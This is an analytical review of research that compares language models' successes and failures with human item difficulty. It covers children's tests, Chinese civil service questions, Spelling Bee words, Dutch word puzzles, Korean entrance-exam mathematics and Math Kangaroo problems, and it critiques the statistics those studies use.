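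In mental rotation, children found two-dimensional shapes easier than three-dimensional ones, while models did better on the three-dimensional shapes. Since every model was near chance on the task, this reversal is weak evidence about how models handle rotation. In theory of mind, children's success differed between questions about facts, emotions and false beliefs, but models did about equally well on all three. In sentence understanding, by contrast, children and models had similar strengths and weaknesses.

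### Small models and younger children

The researchers grouped children by ability to compare their chosen answers with the models'. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the largest models gave answers most like those of the most able children, and the smallest models gave answers most like those of the least able, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size. In mental rotation, all the models matched about equally well, perhaps because none did much better than guessing.

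It is tempting to conclude that small models make childlike mistakes. However, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the researchers used for this comparison, covers right answers as well as wrong ones:

D = Σ d log₂(d / m)

Here d is the share of children who choose an option, m is the share of runs in which the model chooses it, and the sum covers all the options. In the invented example below, the small model gets as many answers right as the younger children but tends to choose different wrong options. The large model is rarely wrong, but its few errors fall on the three wrong options in the same proportions as the children's.

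| | Right answer | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Small model | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Large model | 91% | 4.5% | 3% | 1.5% | 1.17 |

The small model gets the better similarity score, although the large model's mistakes are more like children's. Comparing only wrong answers would rank the large model higher. Small models may therefore resemble younger children partly because their accuracy is similar.

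The number of runs also affects the divergence. The researchers ran each model at least ten times per item and smoothed the results by adding one part in a trillion to every option's share. If 10% of children choose an option and the model never does, that option alone adds about 3.7 bits to the divergence. But a model that chooses an option 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never choosing it in ten runs, so the divergence can be very large just by chance.

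Small models are also sensitive to the wording of the instructions. In preliminary tests, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored between 48% and 84% on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. A change that large could easily make the model resemble a different group of children.

### Exam questions grouped by human success

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Bench*, collected 9,794 reasoning questions from China's civil service exams. For each question, they recorded the share of people who answered correctly and the most common wrong answer. Both come from websites where candidates practise for the exam, so the human data covers only people who chose to prepare online. They translated about half of the questions into English, but the human results come from the Chinese originals.

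Averaged over all the questions, people scored 68.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested on the full set, scored 68.4%. Gemini's average combines 83.4% on text questions with 30.2% on visual puzzles, where random guessing would score 25%. The next table breaks down its accuracy by question type and by how many people answered correctly.

| Share of people correct | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
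|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 43% | 55% | 66% | 74% | 89% |
| Definitions | 38% | 67% | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| Logic | 24% | 62% | 76% | 87% | 95% |
| Visual puzzles | 45% | 24% | 28% | 30% | 36% |

On all three types of text question, the model does better where people do better. For analogies, the correlation between human success rates and the model's accuracy across the five groups is above 0.99.

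But each group's accuracy is an average over many items. The number of questions in each group, and the number the model solved, can be worked out from the published percentages. If every question is assigned the human success rate at the middle of its group's range, the correlation between that rate and whether the model solved the question is only about 0.27 across the 2,407 analogy questions. A model with the same accuracy that failed only the questions people find hardest would reach about 0.78. Human difficulty therefore predicts the model's accuracy on a large group of analogies very well, but only weakly predicts whether it will solve a particular one.

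Qiu and colleagues concluded from the visual puzzles that models lack human-like visual understanding and reasoning, because accuracy hardly changed with how hard people found the puzzles, and some models did best on the hardest group. The flat accuracy is partly a floor effect, since a model that guesses gets about 25% at every level of difficulty. The hardest group also seems to contain only 22 puzzles, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% there is only ten right answers. Across the other groups, its accuracy rises steadily from 24% on the hardest to 36% on the easiest. The easiest group has about 670 puzzles, so 36% is clearly better than guessing. The model was very weak at these puzzles, but the few it could solve were more often the ones people find easy.

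When models were wrong, they chose people's most common wrong answer more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in hard questions are more misleading, for models as well as people. Another possible cause is noise in the human data. If 95 of 100 people answer a question correctly, only five answers determine the most common mistake, and it might well be different for another 100 people. This would lower the measured agreement on easy questions even if models and people tended to make the same mistakes.

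### Equal scores on different questions

In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and models used the same kind of keyword search to answer 500 questions from a collection of 800 documents, including annual reports, restaurant menus and arrest reports. People and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 82%, yet their error consistency, κ, was only 0.24. People solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed.

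People failed 86 questions in total, so the model must have failed 33 of the same questions. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about 15 failures. Some questions are evidently hard for both, but people and the model each solved most of the questions the other failed.

Scores by question type show only part of this difference. When the evidence was spread over several pages of one document, people scored 80% and the model 67%. When it was spread over several documents, people scored 72% and the model 73%.

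The causes of failure differed as well. In 64% of the questions that only people failed, they had found the right page but misread it or misunderstood the question. One person, asked which trousers a dress code did not allow, listed the ones it allowed. Gemini 3 Pro misread the right page in 43% of its own failures and never found the right document in another 43%. People also searched more efficiently. They reached about 50% accuracy with their first query, compared with 12% for the model, which caught up by searching repeatedly.

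Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a κ of about 0.43, which suggests that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. However, the choice of test questions probably increased the agreement between models, because the researchers used 16 models' answers to select most of the questions, preferring those that best separated strong models from weak ones. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a κ of 0.24 also runs from about 0.11 to 0.37, so the true gap could be fairly small.

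The study doesn't include a κ between two people either, so it is hard to judge how low 0.24 is. Many of the human errors look like lapses of attention. People scored 99.4% when the researchers gave them the right pages. A second person would probably have these lapses on different questions, so two people might not agree much more closely than a person and the model. Testing this would require several people to answer each question.

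Between them, people and Gemini 3 Pro solved 467 of the 500 questions, or 93%. A team of both could approach that score if it had a good way to tell which answer to trust when their answers differ.

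## Failures on items that people find easy

One simple way to divide work between people and a model would be to trust the model on items that people find easy. This requires a safe region, meaning a range of difficulty in which the model hardly ever fails. A correlation between human difficulty and the model's errors doesn't establish such a region, because it shows only that the model does worse as items get harder. The table gives the success rates of three invented models on items grouped by how many people solve them.

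| Share of people who solve the items | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |
| Model K | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Model L | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

J's success rates have a correlation of 1 with people's, but J fails 23% of the items that nearly everyone solves. K's correlation is 0.93, yet K never fails an item that at least three quarters of people solve. L's success rate never changes, so it has no correlation with people's, but L fails only 1% of the easy items.

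It takes many items to show that a model rarely fails at a given level of difficulty. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting n independent items all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A model that solves 30 easy items without an error could still have a failure rate of 10%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 items without an error.

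### Language models from 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for safe regions in 32 language models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The models dated from 2020 to 2023, with GPT-4 among the newest. The researchers tested them on five kinds of task, with 15 phrasings of each item.

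| Task | Items | What the solver does | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Adds two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Rearranges 3 to 20 letters into a word | Number of letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Names the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answers multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
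| Transformations | 730 | Reformats or edits information | Length of the text and amount of editing |

To put the five measures on one scale, Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, how likely they thought people were to fail. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage of people expected to fail an item, whereas facility measures how many people actually succeed.

Nearly all the models did worse as expected difficulty rose, except the BLOOM models on addition. But the models also failed some of the easiest items in each task. No LLaMA model got 60% right in the easiest group of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science items up to medium difficulty, the only case where a model came close to being reliable on the easier items.

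Some of these "easy" items were not easy for people. The researchers divided each task into 30 groups of equal size, so the easiest group contains the easiest thirtieth of that task's items, however hard they are. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18 and adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, but naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty of 92. A model that misses the Toronto question hasn't failed an item that most people find easy. Failures on short anagrams are stronger evidence against a safe region.

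The 15 phrasings also affect the result. A model that solves an item in 14 phrasings and fails in one scores 93% on that item, so its success rate on a group of items can be below 100% even if it can solve every item in the group. This matters to users, who usually try one phrasing and don't know whether it is a good one.

A model without a safe region would still be fairly dependable if it declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. But Zhou and colleagues found that early models often gave no usable answer, while later ones, trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer. The models did not reliably decline more often on harder items. Participants who checked the models' answers also missed some errors. They seldom accepted wrong answers on easy additions or on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple, but they did so more often on other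 items.

These models are now old, and the study excluded models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues separately collected examples of similar failures in four later models. One of them, o1-preview, was an early OpenAI model that reasoned before answering. It unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Because the researchers picked these examples by hand, the examples don't show how often such failures happened.

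### Predicting success on single items

If a model has no broad safe region, users might still be able to predict which items it will solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried this with 15 language models and 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. They scored every item on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the amount of material to read. Most of the scales run from 0 to 5 or above. An item might need little reasoning but a lot of specialist knowledge, and a single measure of difficulty would hide that difference.

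GPT-4o assigned the scores, using written descriptions of each level. On a sample of items, its scores closely matched the consensus scores of five people. The scores describe what an item requires rather than how many people would solve it, so this isn't a comparison with human difficulty in the usual sense.

For each model, the researchers trained a statistical predictor to estimate the chance of success from an item's scores. They measured how often it gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one the model failed. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 84% on items from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of the training data, and 75% on benchmarks left out entirely. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an "accuracy" of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the study is 0.88 on this ranking measure, which is not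 the share of predictions that were right.

The same approach helps explain why a model can look strong at "reasoning" on one benchmark and weak on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. GPT-4o rated typical GSM8K problems at level 2 or below for reasoning and typical OlymMATH problems at about level 4.

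The predictions could help define a safe region, for instance by accepting only items with a predicted success rate above 99%. This requires the predictions to be accurate for those items in particular. Predicted success rates differed from actual ones by an average of one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. These averages cover the whole range of predictions, so they don't establish how often the model fails when the predicted rate is 99%. If the actual rate for those items were 97%, the model would fail three times as often as predicted.

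### Words that people find and models miss

In the daily *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzle, players make words of at least four letters from a set of seven. Every word must contain one particular letter, and players can reuse letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared models with players on 58 of these puzzles, using success rates from 10,000 players per puzzle for every accepted word. Tuck and Verma tested seven models in 39 configurations, running some both with and without reasoning and with different length limits.

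Words that fewer players found were also harder for the models, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But the models missed some words that most players found.

| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% | 4 |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% | 5 |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% | 3 |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% | 3 |
| acai | 84.2% | 97.4% | 3 |
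| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% | 3 |

These miss rates are weak evidence about the best models, because 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, an open family that did poorly. The models found only 27.5% of four-letter words across all configurations. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model in the study, found 68% of all words at its best setting.

The published percentages set some limits on how GPT-5-mini did. "Loll" appeared in three puzzles, so the 39 configurations made 117 attempts at it, and a miss rate of 98.3% means two succeeded. GPT-5-mini made nine of those attempts, so it missed "loll" at least seven times. The same holds for "illicit". For "data", 12 of 195 attempts succeeded and GPT-5-mini made 15, so it could have found the word anywhere from 0 to 12 times.

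The contest also favoured the players in some ways. They could see a grid of how many words remained for each first letter and length, whereas the models had no information about how many words to find. "Acai" and "loll" each appeared in three of the 58 puzzles, so regular players may have learned to look for them. Omitting a word is also a different kind of failure from giving a wrong answer, especially as the models were told to include only words they were confident about.

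Tuck and Verma hypothesize that models overlook valid words with unusual spelling patterns because the models assign those letter sequences low probability. Another possible explanation is that the models tend to use each letter only once. All ten words that Tuck and Verma list as systematic failures repeat a letter, including "data" and "toon", whose spelling is otherwise ordinary. A test could compare words with and without repeated letters, matched for frequency and length.

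### Dutch word puzzles and a newer model

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, provide evidence on a much stronger model. Each of their 200 puzzles has three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. In one example, the clues describe a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle, from a group of nine volunteers. The two who attempted all 200 solved 49.5% and 61%.

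The researchers gave every model each puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time. The table groups the results by how many of the three people solved the puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model from July 2026, and Gemma 3 27B was the best of the open models tested.

| People who solved the puzzle | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 43 | 47 | 53 | 57 |
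| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All four rows rise from left to right, so puzzles that are harder for people are generally harder for these models too. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, and still failed 4.7% of its attempts at the ones that all three solved, down from 12.6% without reasoning.

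Three people are too few to identify easy puzzles reliably. If 60% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, all three people would solve it 22% of the time, so some puzzles in the last column are probably moderately difficult. If only 30% of speakers could solve a puzzle, all three would miss it 34% of the time. The last column also has only 57 puzzles, so the model's true failure rate on such puzzles could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

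Van Noord and Voors examined the 28 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that they had first marked wrong for one order of the clues. They accepted three as valid alternatives. In seven cases, the model reached its length limit without answering. Most of the other wrong answers fitted two of the clues but not the third. A higher limit might not have helped much, because models that reached the existing limit had mostly been reconsidering the same candidates.

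### Korean entrance-exam mathematics

KCSAT-ML contains 664 mathematics questions from Korea's university entrance exams labelled 2014 to 2025. Park and colleagues analysed the 339 that have student error rates (1 minus facility). The rates come from EBSi, a website run by Korea's public educational broadcaster, which collects answers from a large share of the students immediately after each exam. The exam's organiser doesn't publish error rates for single questions.

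Rates calculated from answers that students send in are very precise, but these students may differ from those who don't send in their answers. Students also sat different versions of the exam or chose different electives, so the group answering changes from question to question.

Of the 339 questions, 148 have an error rate of up to 50%, 113 have a rate of 51% to 75%, and 78 have a higher rate. Park and colleagues call the first group easy, although it can include questions that half of the students failed. The easiest questions have no published error rates, so the benchmark gives little information about questions that nearly every student solves.

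Students answered 203 of the questions as multiple choice, but the models had to answer them without seeing any options. Lucky guesses could therefore raise the students' scores but not the models'. This difference matters least for the hard questions, because students had to write their own answers to 69 of those 78.

#### Student error rates and examiners' points

The student error rate predicted models' average accuracy better than the examiners' points did, and it had twice the weight in a regression that used both. But every question was worth either three or four points, so the points could only divide the questions into two groups. The comparison therefore doesn't show that examiners are poor judges of difficulty.

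Park and colleagues also combined five predictors: the error rate, the points, the version or elective, the length of the question, and whether it had a figure. Together these explained 44% of the variation in how hard questions were for models without test-time scaling, and 42% with it. Leaving out the error rate lowered these figures by 8 and 11 percentage points, more than leaving out any other predictor. With test-time scaling, leaving out the length of the question lowered the figure by nearly as much.

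#### Gains on hard questions

Models without test-time scaling were generally told to give only the final answer, and many scored below 10%. When allowed to reason, models wrote about 100 more tokens (short pieces of text) for each additional percentage point of students who got a question wrong. They therefore wrote about 8,000 more tokens on a question that 90% of students fail than on one that 10% fail.

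Averaged over all the models, accuracy rose from 46% to 83% on easy questions, from 33% to 70% on medium ones and from 25% to 59% on hard ones. Park and colleagues conclude from a finer breakdown that the gain peaks at moderate difficulty. But these averages show gains of 37 points on both easy and medium questions and 33 on hard ones, so any peak is slight.

They also report that, on the hardest questions, a small model with test-time scaling can beat a larger one without it, and they call this anti-scaling. The table shows how many questions each version of Qwen3-VL solved out of the 23 with a student error rate of at least 93%. The Thinking versions had extra training in reasoning.

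| Version | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, final answer only | – | 0 |
| Instruct, allowed to show its work | 6 | 9 |
| Thinking | 9 | 6 |

The larger model scored zero when answers were at most four tokens long. When both models could write out their reasoning, the larger one did better in one version and the smaller one in the other. The result shows how much written reasoning helps on very hard questions, but it does not show that larger models are worse at them.

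#### Losses on easier questions

Test-time scaling also made models fail some questions they had solved without it, which Park and colleagues call overthinking. Of the 204 questions with a student error rate below 60%, Qwen3-VL-32B failed 11 (5.4%) in this way, the related Qwen3-30B-A3B failed seven, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B failed four. On one question, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, after 576 tokens. With more reasoning, it wrote more than 3,000 tokens and answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts.

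For the two Qwen models, however, the researchers had compared an Instruct version with a separately trained Thinking version. When they used the same Instruct version throughout, each lost only three questions, so most of the original losses came with the change of model and can't be attributed to extra reasoning alone. The baseline answers in the Qwen3-VL-32B examples are also about 950 to 3,600 tokens long, though the model's final-answer-only responses averaged five tokens. These examples seem to compare some written reasoning with more written reasoning.

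Losses of two to four questions out of 204 are so small that many could be due to chance. The drop in GPT-OSS-120B's overall accuracy from 74.9% to 67.6%, or about 25 questions, is stronger evidence that extra reasoning can hurt. If the model lost only four of the easier questions, most of its losses were on harder ones, which doesn't fit the idea that overthinking mainly affects easy questions.

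The best models came close to a safe region on this exam. Gemini 3 Pro made two errors at its highest setting. Even if both were on the 148 easy questions, its true failure rate on such questions is probably below about 4%. This is impressive because students get some of these questions wrong half of the time. But the result applies to one kind of mathematics, and the Dutch puzzles show that a strong model can still fail more often elsewhere.

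#### The slope analysis

Park and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model to predict its error rate from the students' error rate. They report that test-time scaling changed the slope in opposite directions for weak and strong models. For the small Qwen3-VL-2B, the slope rose from 0.44 to 0.88, so its failures followed student difficulty more closely. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 0.74 to 0.14, because few errors remained even on hard questions.

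The published lines can't all be correct. A line fitted in the usual way passes through the point given by the students' average error rate and the model's. Gemini 3 Pro's line has a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of −3.8 percentage points, so it predicts a negative error rate for every question, even −2.8% for one that every student fails, yet the model made some errors. GPT-5.1's line predicts an error rate of at most 4.6%, but that model failed 6.8% of the questions at its highest setting. The flattening for strong models is still believable, since a model that makes only two errors must have a nearly flat line, whichever questions it misses.

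#### Checks for memorised answers

The questions are public, so models may have seen them during training. Park and colleagues offer three reasons to think that memorised answers don't explain the results:

- GPT-5's training data ends around September 2024, and its accuracy did not drop on the exam held that November.
- The benefit of test-time scaling was similar for old and new exams.
- Most models did very badly when they had to give the answer immediately, which would be strange if they remembered it.

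The November 2024 exam is a weak test because the benchmark averages only 28 questions per exam year. With 28 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a moderate drop could easily go unnoticed. The poor immediate answers are better evidence that models did not memorise the final answers, but a model could have learned a solution that it reproduces only when it writes out its work. Park and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

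### Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain

Park and colleagues introduced a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG) to find out whether test-time scaling helps more on hard or on easy questions. It takes three steps:

1. For the easy and the hard questions separately, count those on which the model's error rate is above the students' and those on which it is below.
2. Divide the number above by the total of the two counts. Call the result S, the share of questions on which the model does worse than students.
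3. Calculate S with and without test-time scaling, and compare the reductions:

   DRG = (S for hard questions without − S for hard questions with) − (S for easy questions without − S for easy questions with)

If a model answers each question once, its error rate on each question is either 0 or 1. The students' error rate lies in between, so the model does worse than students exactly when it gets the question wrong. S is then the model's failure rate, and DRG is its accuracy gain on hard questions minus its gain on easy ones.

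This shows a problem with using DRG to describe where a model fails. The table applies DRG to an invented model that ends up solving every item, and to models A and B from the ten-item table, assuming that A and B solved nothing without test-time scaling. Items 1 to 7 count as easy and items 9 and 10 as hard.

| | Easy, before | Hard, before | Easy, after | Hard, after | DRG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
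| Perfect model | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% | +20 |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −100 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 57% | 100% | +43 |

The perfect model gets +20 even though it has no failures to locate. Model A fails only on items that people also fail and gets the lowest value, while model B fails the items people find easiest and gets the highest. Park and colleagues' opening illustration mistakenly reverses this order, giving +18 to a model that fails on hard questions and −4 to one that fails on easy questions.

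DRG also depends heavily on the starting point. If a model ends up solving nearly everything, its gains nearly equal its earlier failure rates, so DRG describes the model before test-time scaling. DRG hardly changed when models got a larger reasoning budget, with a correlation of 0.94 between the values at the lowest and highest budgets, partly because both values use the same starting point.

If a model attempts each question five times, one success is enough to do better than students on a question that 90% of them fail, but it needs four successes on a question that 30% fail. Small improvements on hard questions can therefore count for more than larger ones on easy questions. This may partly explain why DRG had a correlation of only 0.50 with the plain difference in accuracy gains. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRG was +24.3 points while the plain difference was −0.5.

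Park and colleagues use DRG to argue that models with similar accuracy can fail in opposite places. One of their main examples compares Claude Sonnet 4, which has a DRG of −4.0, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these models' accuracies are not similar: in the full results, they are 31.9% and 49.3% at the highest setting. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are closer in accuracy, at 94.1% and 93.2%, and have DRG values of −4.0 and +18.0. However, DRG measures where the models improved, so these two could still fail on the same questions.

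Moving the boundaries between easy and hard questions changed the ranking of models by DRG only a little, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. The measure is therefore fairly stable, but it still leaves information out. Reporting failure rates on easy and hard questions, each with and without test-time scaling, would show where a model improved and where it still fails.

Park and colleagues warn against treating a high DRG as a sign of better reasoning. Their data contain answers but not the reasoning behind them, and a model may solve a hard question by a method that no student would use.

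## Children's mathematics contests and the problem of figures

Math Kangaroo is an international multiple-choice mathematics contest for schoolchildren. Its problems are closer to puzzles than to textbook exercises. The American edition has exams for every grade from 1 to 12, roughly ages six to eighteen, so it seems well suited to testing whether models fail on the same problems as children. A large comparison in 2024 found that models did better on the exams for older children than on those for younger children, and the researchers took this as a sign that models don't reason as people do. A simpler explanation is that the exams for younger children contain more pictures.

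### The American contest

*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used all 840 problems from the American contests of 2020 to 2024. Each year has six exams, one for each pair of grades. The exams for grades 1–2 and 3–4 have 24 problems each and the others have 30, which gives 120 problems over the five years at each of the two youngest levels and 150 at each of the other four. Every problem has five options and is worth three, four or five points, with more points for those the organisers expect to be harder.

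Nearly 30,000 children took part each year, though far fewer from grades 9 to 12 than from the lower grades. They had all entered a mathematics contest, so their results probably overstate how many ordinary pupils could solve each problem.

Cherian and colleagues reasoned that a model with human-like mathematical reasoning should do better on the exams for younger children and, within an exam, on the problems that more children solve. The models did not do better on the exams for younger children. Gemini-Pro scored 26% on the exams for grades 1–2 and 41% on those for grades 11–12. GPT-4o rose from 43% to 50%, which could be chance, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 38% to 44%, with a dip to 31% in grades 5–6. All three models are long outdated.

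Children's average scores hardly change with age, ranging from 59% to 70% across the twelve grades, because the organisers write each exam for its own age group. Facility can therefore rank the problems within an exam, but it can't compare a problem for six-year-olds with one for seventeen-year-olds. Even within a single exam, facility depends on the children's grade. First-graders averaged 59% and second-graders 68% on the same problems.

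### Agreement within each exam

To test the second expectation, Cherian and colleagues correlated the models' right and wrong answers with five measures from the contest. Three models and twelve grades gave 36 correlations per measure.

| Measure | A positive correlation means the model does better on problems that | Grades 1–8 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | more children solve | −0.09 to 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
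| Discrimination | separate the top and bottom fifths of children more sharply | −0.25 to 0.17 | −0.18 to −0.09 |
| Points | are worth fewer points | −0.10 to 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Entropy | children's answers are more scattered on | −0.26 to 0.10 | −0.24 to −0.18 |
| Time | (unclear) | −0.17 to 0.14 | −0.27 to −0.07 |

Cherian and colleagues write in their abstract that models' abilities have no significant correlation with those of young children, and conclude that different problems are difficult for models. The correlations with facility are weak, but 31 of the 36 are positive. With 150 problems, a correlation as strong as 0.26 would arise by chance only about once in 800 tests. At least 11 of the 36 are significant at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance. The 36 tests overlap because paired grades took the same exam, and the largest result in any such set is partly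 due to luck. But all twelve correlations for grades 9 to 12 are at least 0.16, which is hard to explain by chance.

The agreement is still slight. For a model with 50% accuracy and evenly spread facilities, the correlation could reach 0.87, so a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the model's successes and failures unexplained. Noise in the models' answers causes part of the shortfall. GPT-4o's score for grades 1–2 had a standard deviation of seven percentage points between runs.

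The results for entropy, which is high when children's answers are scattered, also suggest some agreement between models and children. Cherian and colleagues code a correct answer as 1, so a negative correlation means that models fail more often on problems that divide children. They concluded the opposite, that these problems do not confuse models much.

They probably did not reverse the coding for entropy alone. With five options, a problem that 90% of children solve has an entropy of at most 0.67 bits, and one that 30% solve has at least 0.88. A model that does better on problems with high facility will therefore tend to do worse on problems with high entropy, as the table suggests.

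The time measure is harder to interpret. Cherian and colleagues used the times of children who took the exam remotely, and called a problem hard if it took longer than the median. They found negative correlations between this measure and model performance, and report the surprising result that models more easily solve problems that take children longer. But they don't state whether a hard problem counts as 1 or 0. If it counts as 1, the negative correlations mean that models do worse on problems that take children longer, which is unsurprising.

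That reading fits the other measures better. In grades 11–12, Gemini-Pro did better on problems that more children solve and on problems worth fewer points, so it would be surprising if it also did better on problems that took children longer. That could still happen if children rush the hardest problems or give up on them, which would make those problems look quick. Without knowing how the times were coded, we can't draw a conclusion from them in either direction.

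Discrimination has a similar problem. Cherian and colleagues suggest that models do better on low-discrimination problems because solvers can pick out the answer without much reasoning. But problems that nearly everyone solves can't have high discrimination, so a model that does better on easy problems will often do better on low-discrimination ones too, whatever method it uses.

### Figures and the grade trend

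The exams also differ in how many problems have figures. In Cherian and colleagues' data, 89% of the problems for grades 1–2 have figures, compared with 49% for grades 11–12. Most problems on a recent exam for the youngest children are visual or logical, such as matching pictures, tracing mazes and flipping tokens, according to Math Kangaroo USA's summary, *2026 Questions 1-2* (2026).

The next table separates the two kinds of problem. In the columns for each model, "all" is its accuracy on the whole exam.

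| Grades | Problems with figures | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, figures | GPT-4o, text only | Gemini-Pro, all | Gemini-Pro, figures | Gemini-Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 43% | 36% | 92% | 26% | 21% | 69% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 37% | 30% | 72% | 28% | 20% | 72% |
| 5–6 | 83% | 36% | 31% | 58% | 25% | 22% | 42% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 47% | 38% | 62% | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 43% | 32% | 56% | 39% | 22% | 58% |
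| 11–12 | 49% | 50% | 33% | 66% | 41% | 21% | 61% |

Gemini-Pro's accuracy on problems with figures was about 21% at every level, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. On text problems, it did no better in grades 11–12 than in grades 1–2. Its overall score rose by 15 points only because the exams for older children contained more text problems, which it was better at solving. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole dataset disappears or reverses within each of its parts.

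GPT-4o shows the same reversal. In grades 11–12 it did slightly worse on figure problems and much worse on text problems than in grades 1–2, yet its overall score was higher. The effect of the mix can be removed by giving both exams the same share of figures. If 89% of the problems for grades 11–12 had figures, and GPT-4o kept its accuracy on each kind, it would score

0.892 × 33% + 0.108 × 66% = 36%

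That is below its 43% for grades 1–2. The same calculation gives Gemini-Pro 25%, compared with 26% for grades 1–2. A newer Claude Sonnet model, which Cherian and colleagues added in a later version of the study, would fall from 52% to 34%.

The fall on text problems is less certain than the table suggests. The exams for grades 1–2 contain only 13 text problems in five years, and GPT-4o solved 12 of them. If its true success rate were 75%, it would solve 12 or more about 13% of the time. But there is no longer evidence that models did better on problems for older children, which was the pattern that needed explaining. Cherian and colleagues mention the larger number of text puzzles as a possible cause, but still describe the trend as counter-intuitive.

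Over the whole dataset, children did about equally well on problems with figures (67% solved) and without them (66%), while GPT-4o solved 34% of those with figures and 63% of those without. The published results for children by kind of problem match the averages for the older grade in each pair. OpenAI's o1-preview, which the researchers tested only on text problems, solved 90% of them, well above the children's average.

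This difference may also help explain the weak correlations within exams. In grades 11–12, GPT-4o's success has a correlation of 0.33 with whether a problem has a figure, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 with facility. In grades 1–2, the correlations are 0.35 with having a figure and at most 0.16 with facility. Because figures matter much more to the model's success than to children's, they lower the agreement between the two, even if both find the same problems hard among those with figures and among those without. Correlating the model's answers with facility separately for figure and text problems would test this.

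### The Catalan contest

Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), in *M3Kang*, studied a larger collection of 1,747 problems from the Catalan edition of the contest, which they translated into English and many other languages. For the 2024 contest, they also had per-problem results for more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18, who took exams at eight levels. These results cover 114 problems, or about 14 per level.

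In the 2024 contest, problems with figures were easier than text problems for students but harder for models. Over the whole collection, every model that scored above chance did worse on problems with figures than on text problems, at every level. The comparison with students is stronger evidence of a weakness with figures than the models' low scores alone, because it rules out the possibility that these problems are harder for everyone.

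The models have trouble with diagrams and drawings that contain something the solver needs. The presence of an image alone can't account for the gap, because Torres-Camps and colleagues gave the models every problem as both an image and text, so even problems without figures came with a picture of their wording.

#### An attempt to repeat the correlations

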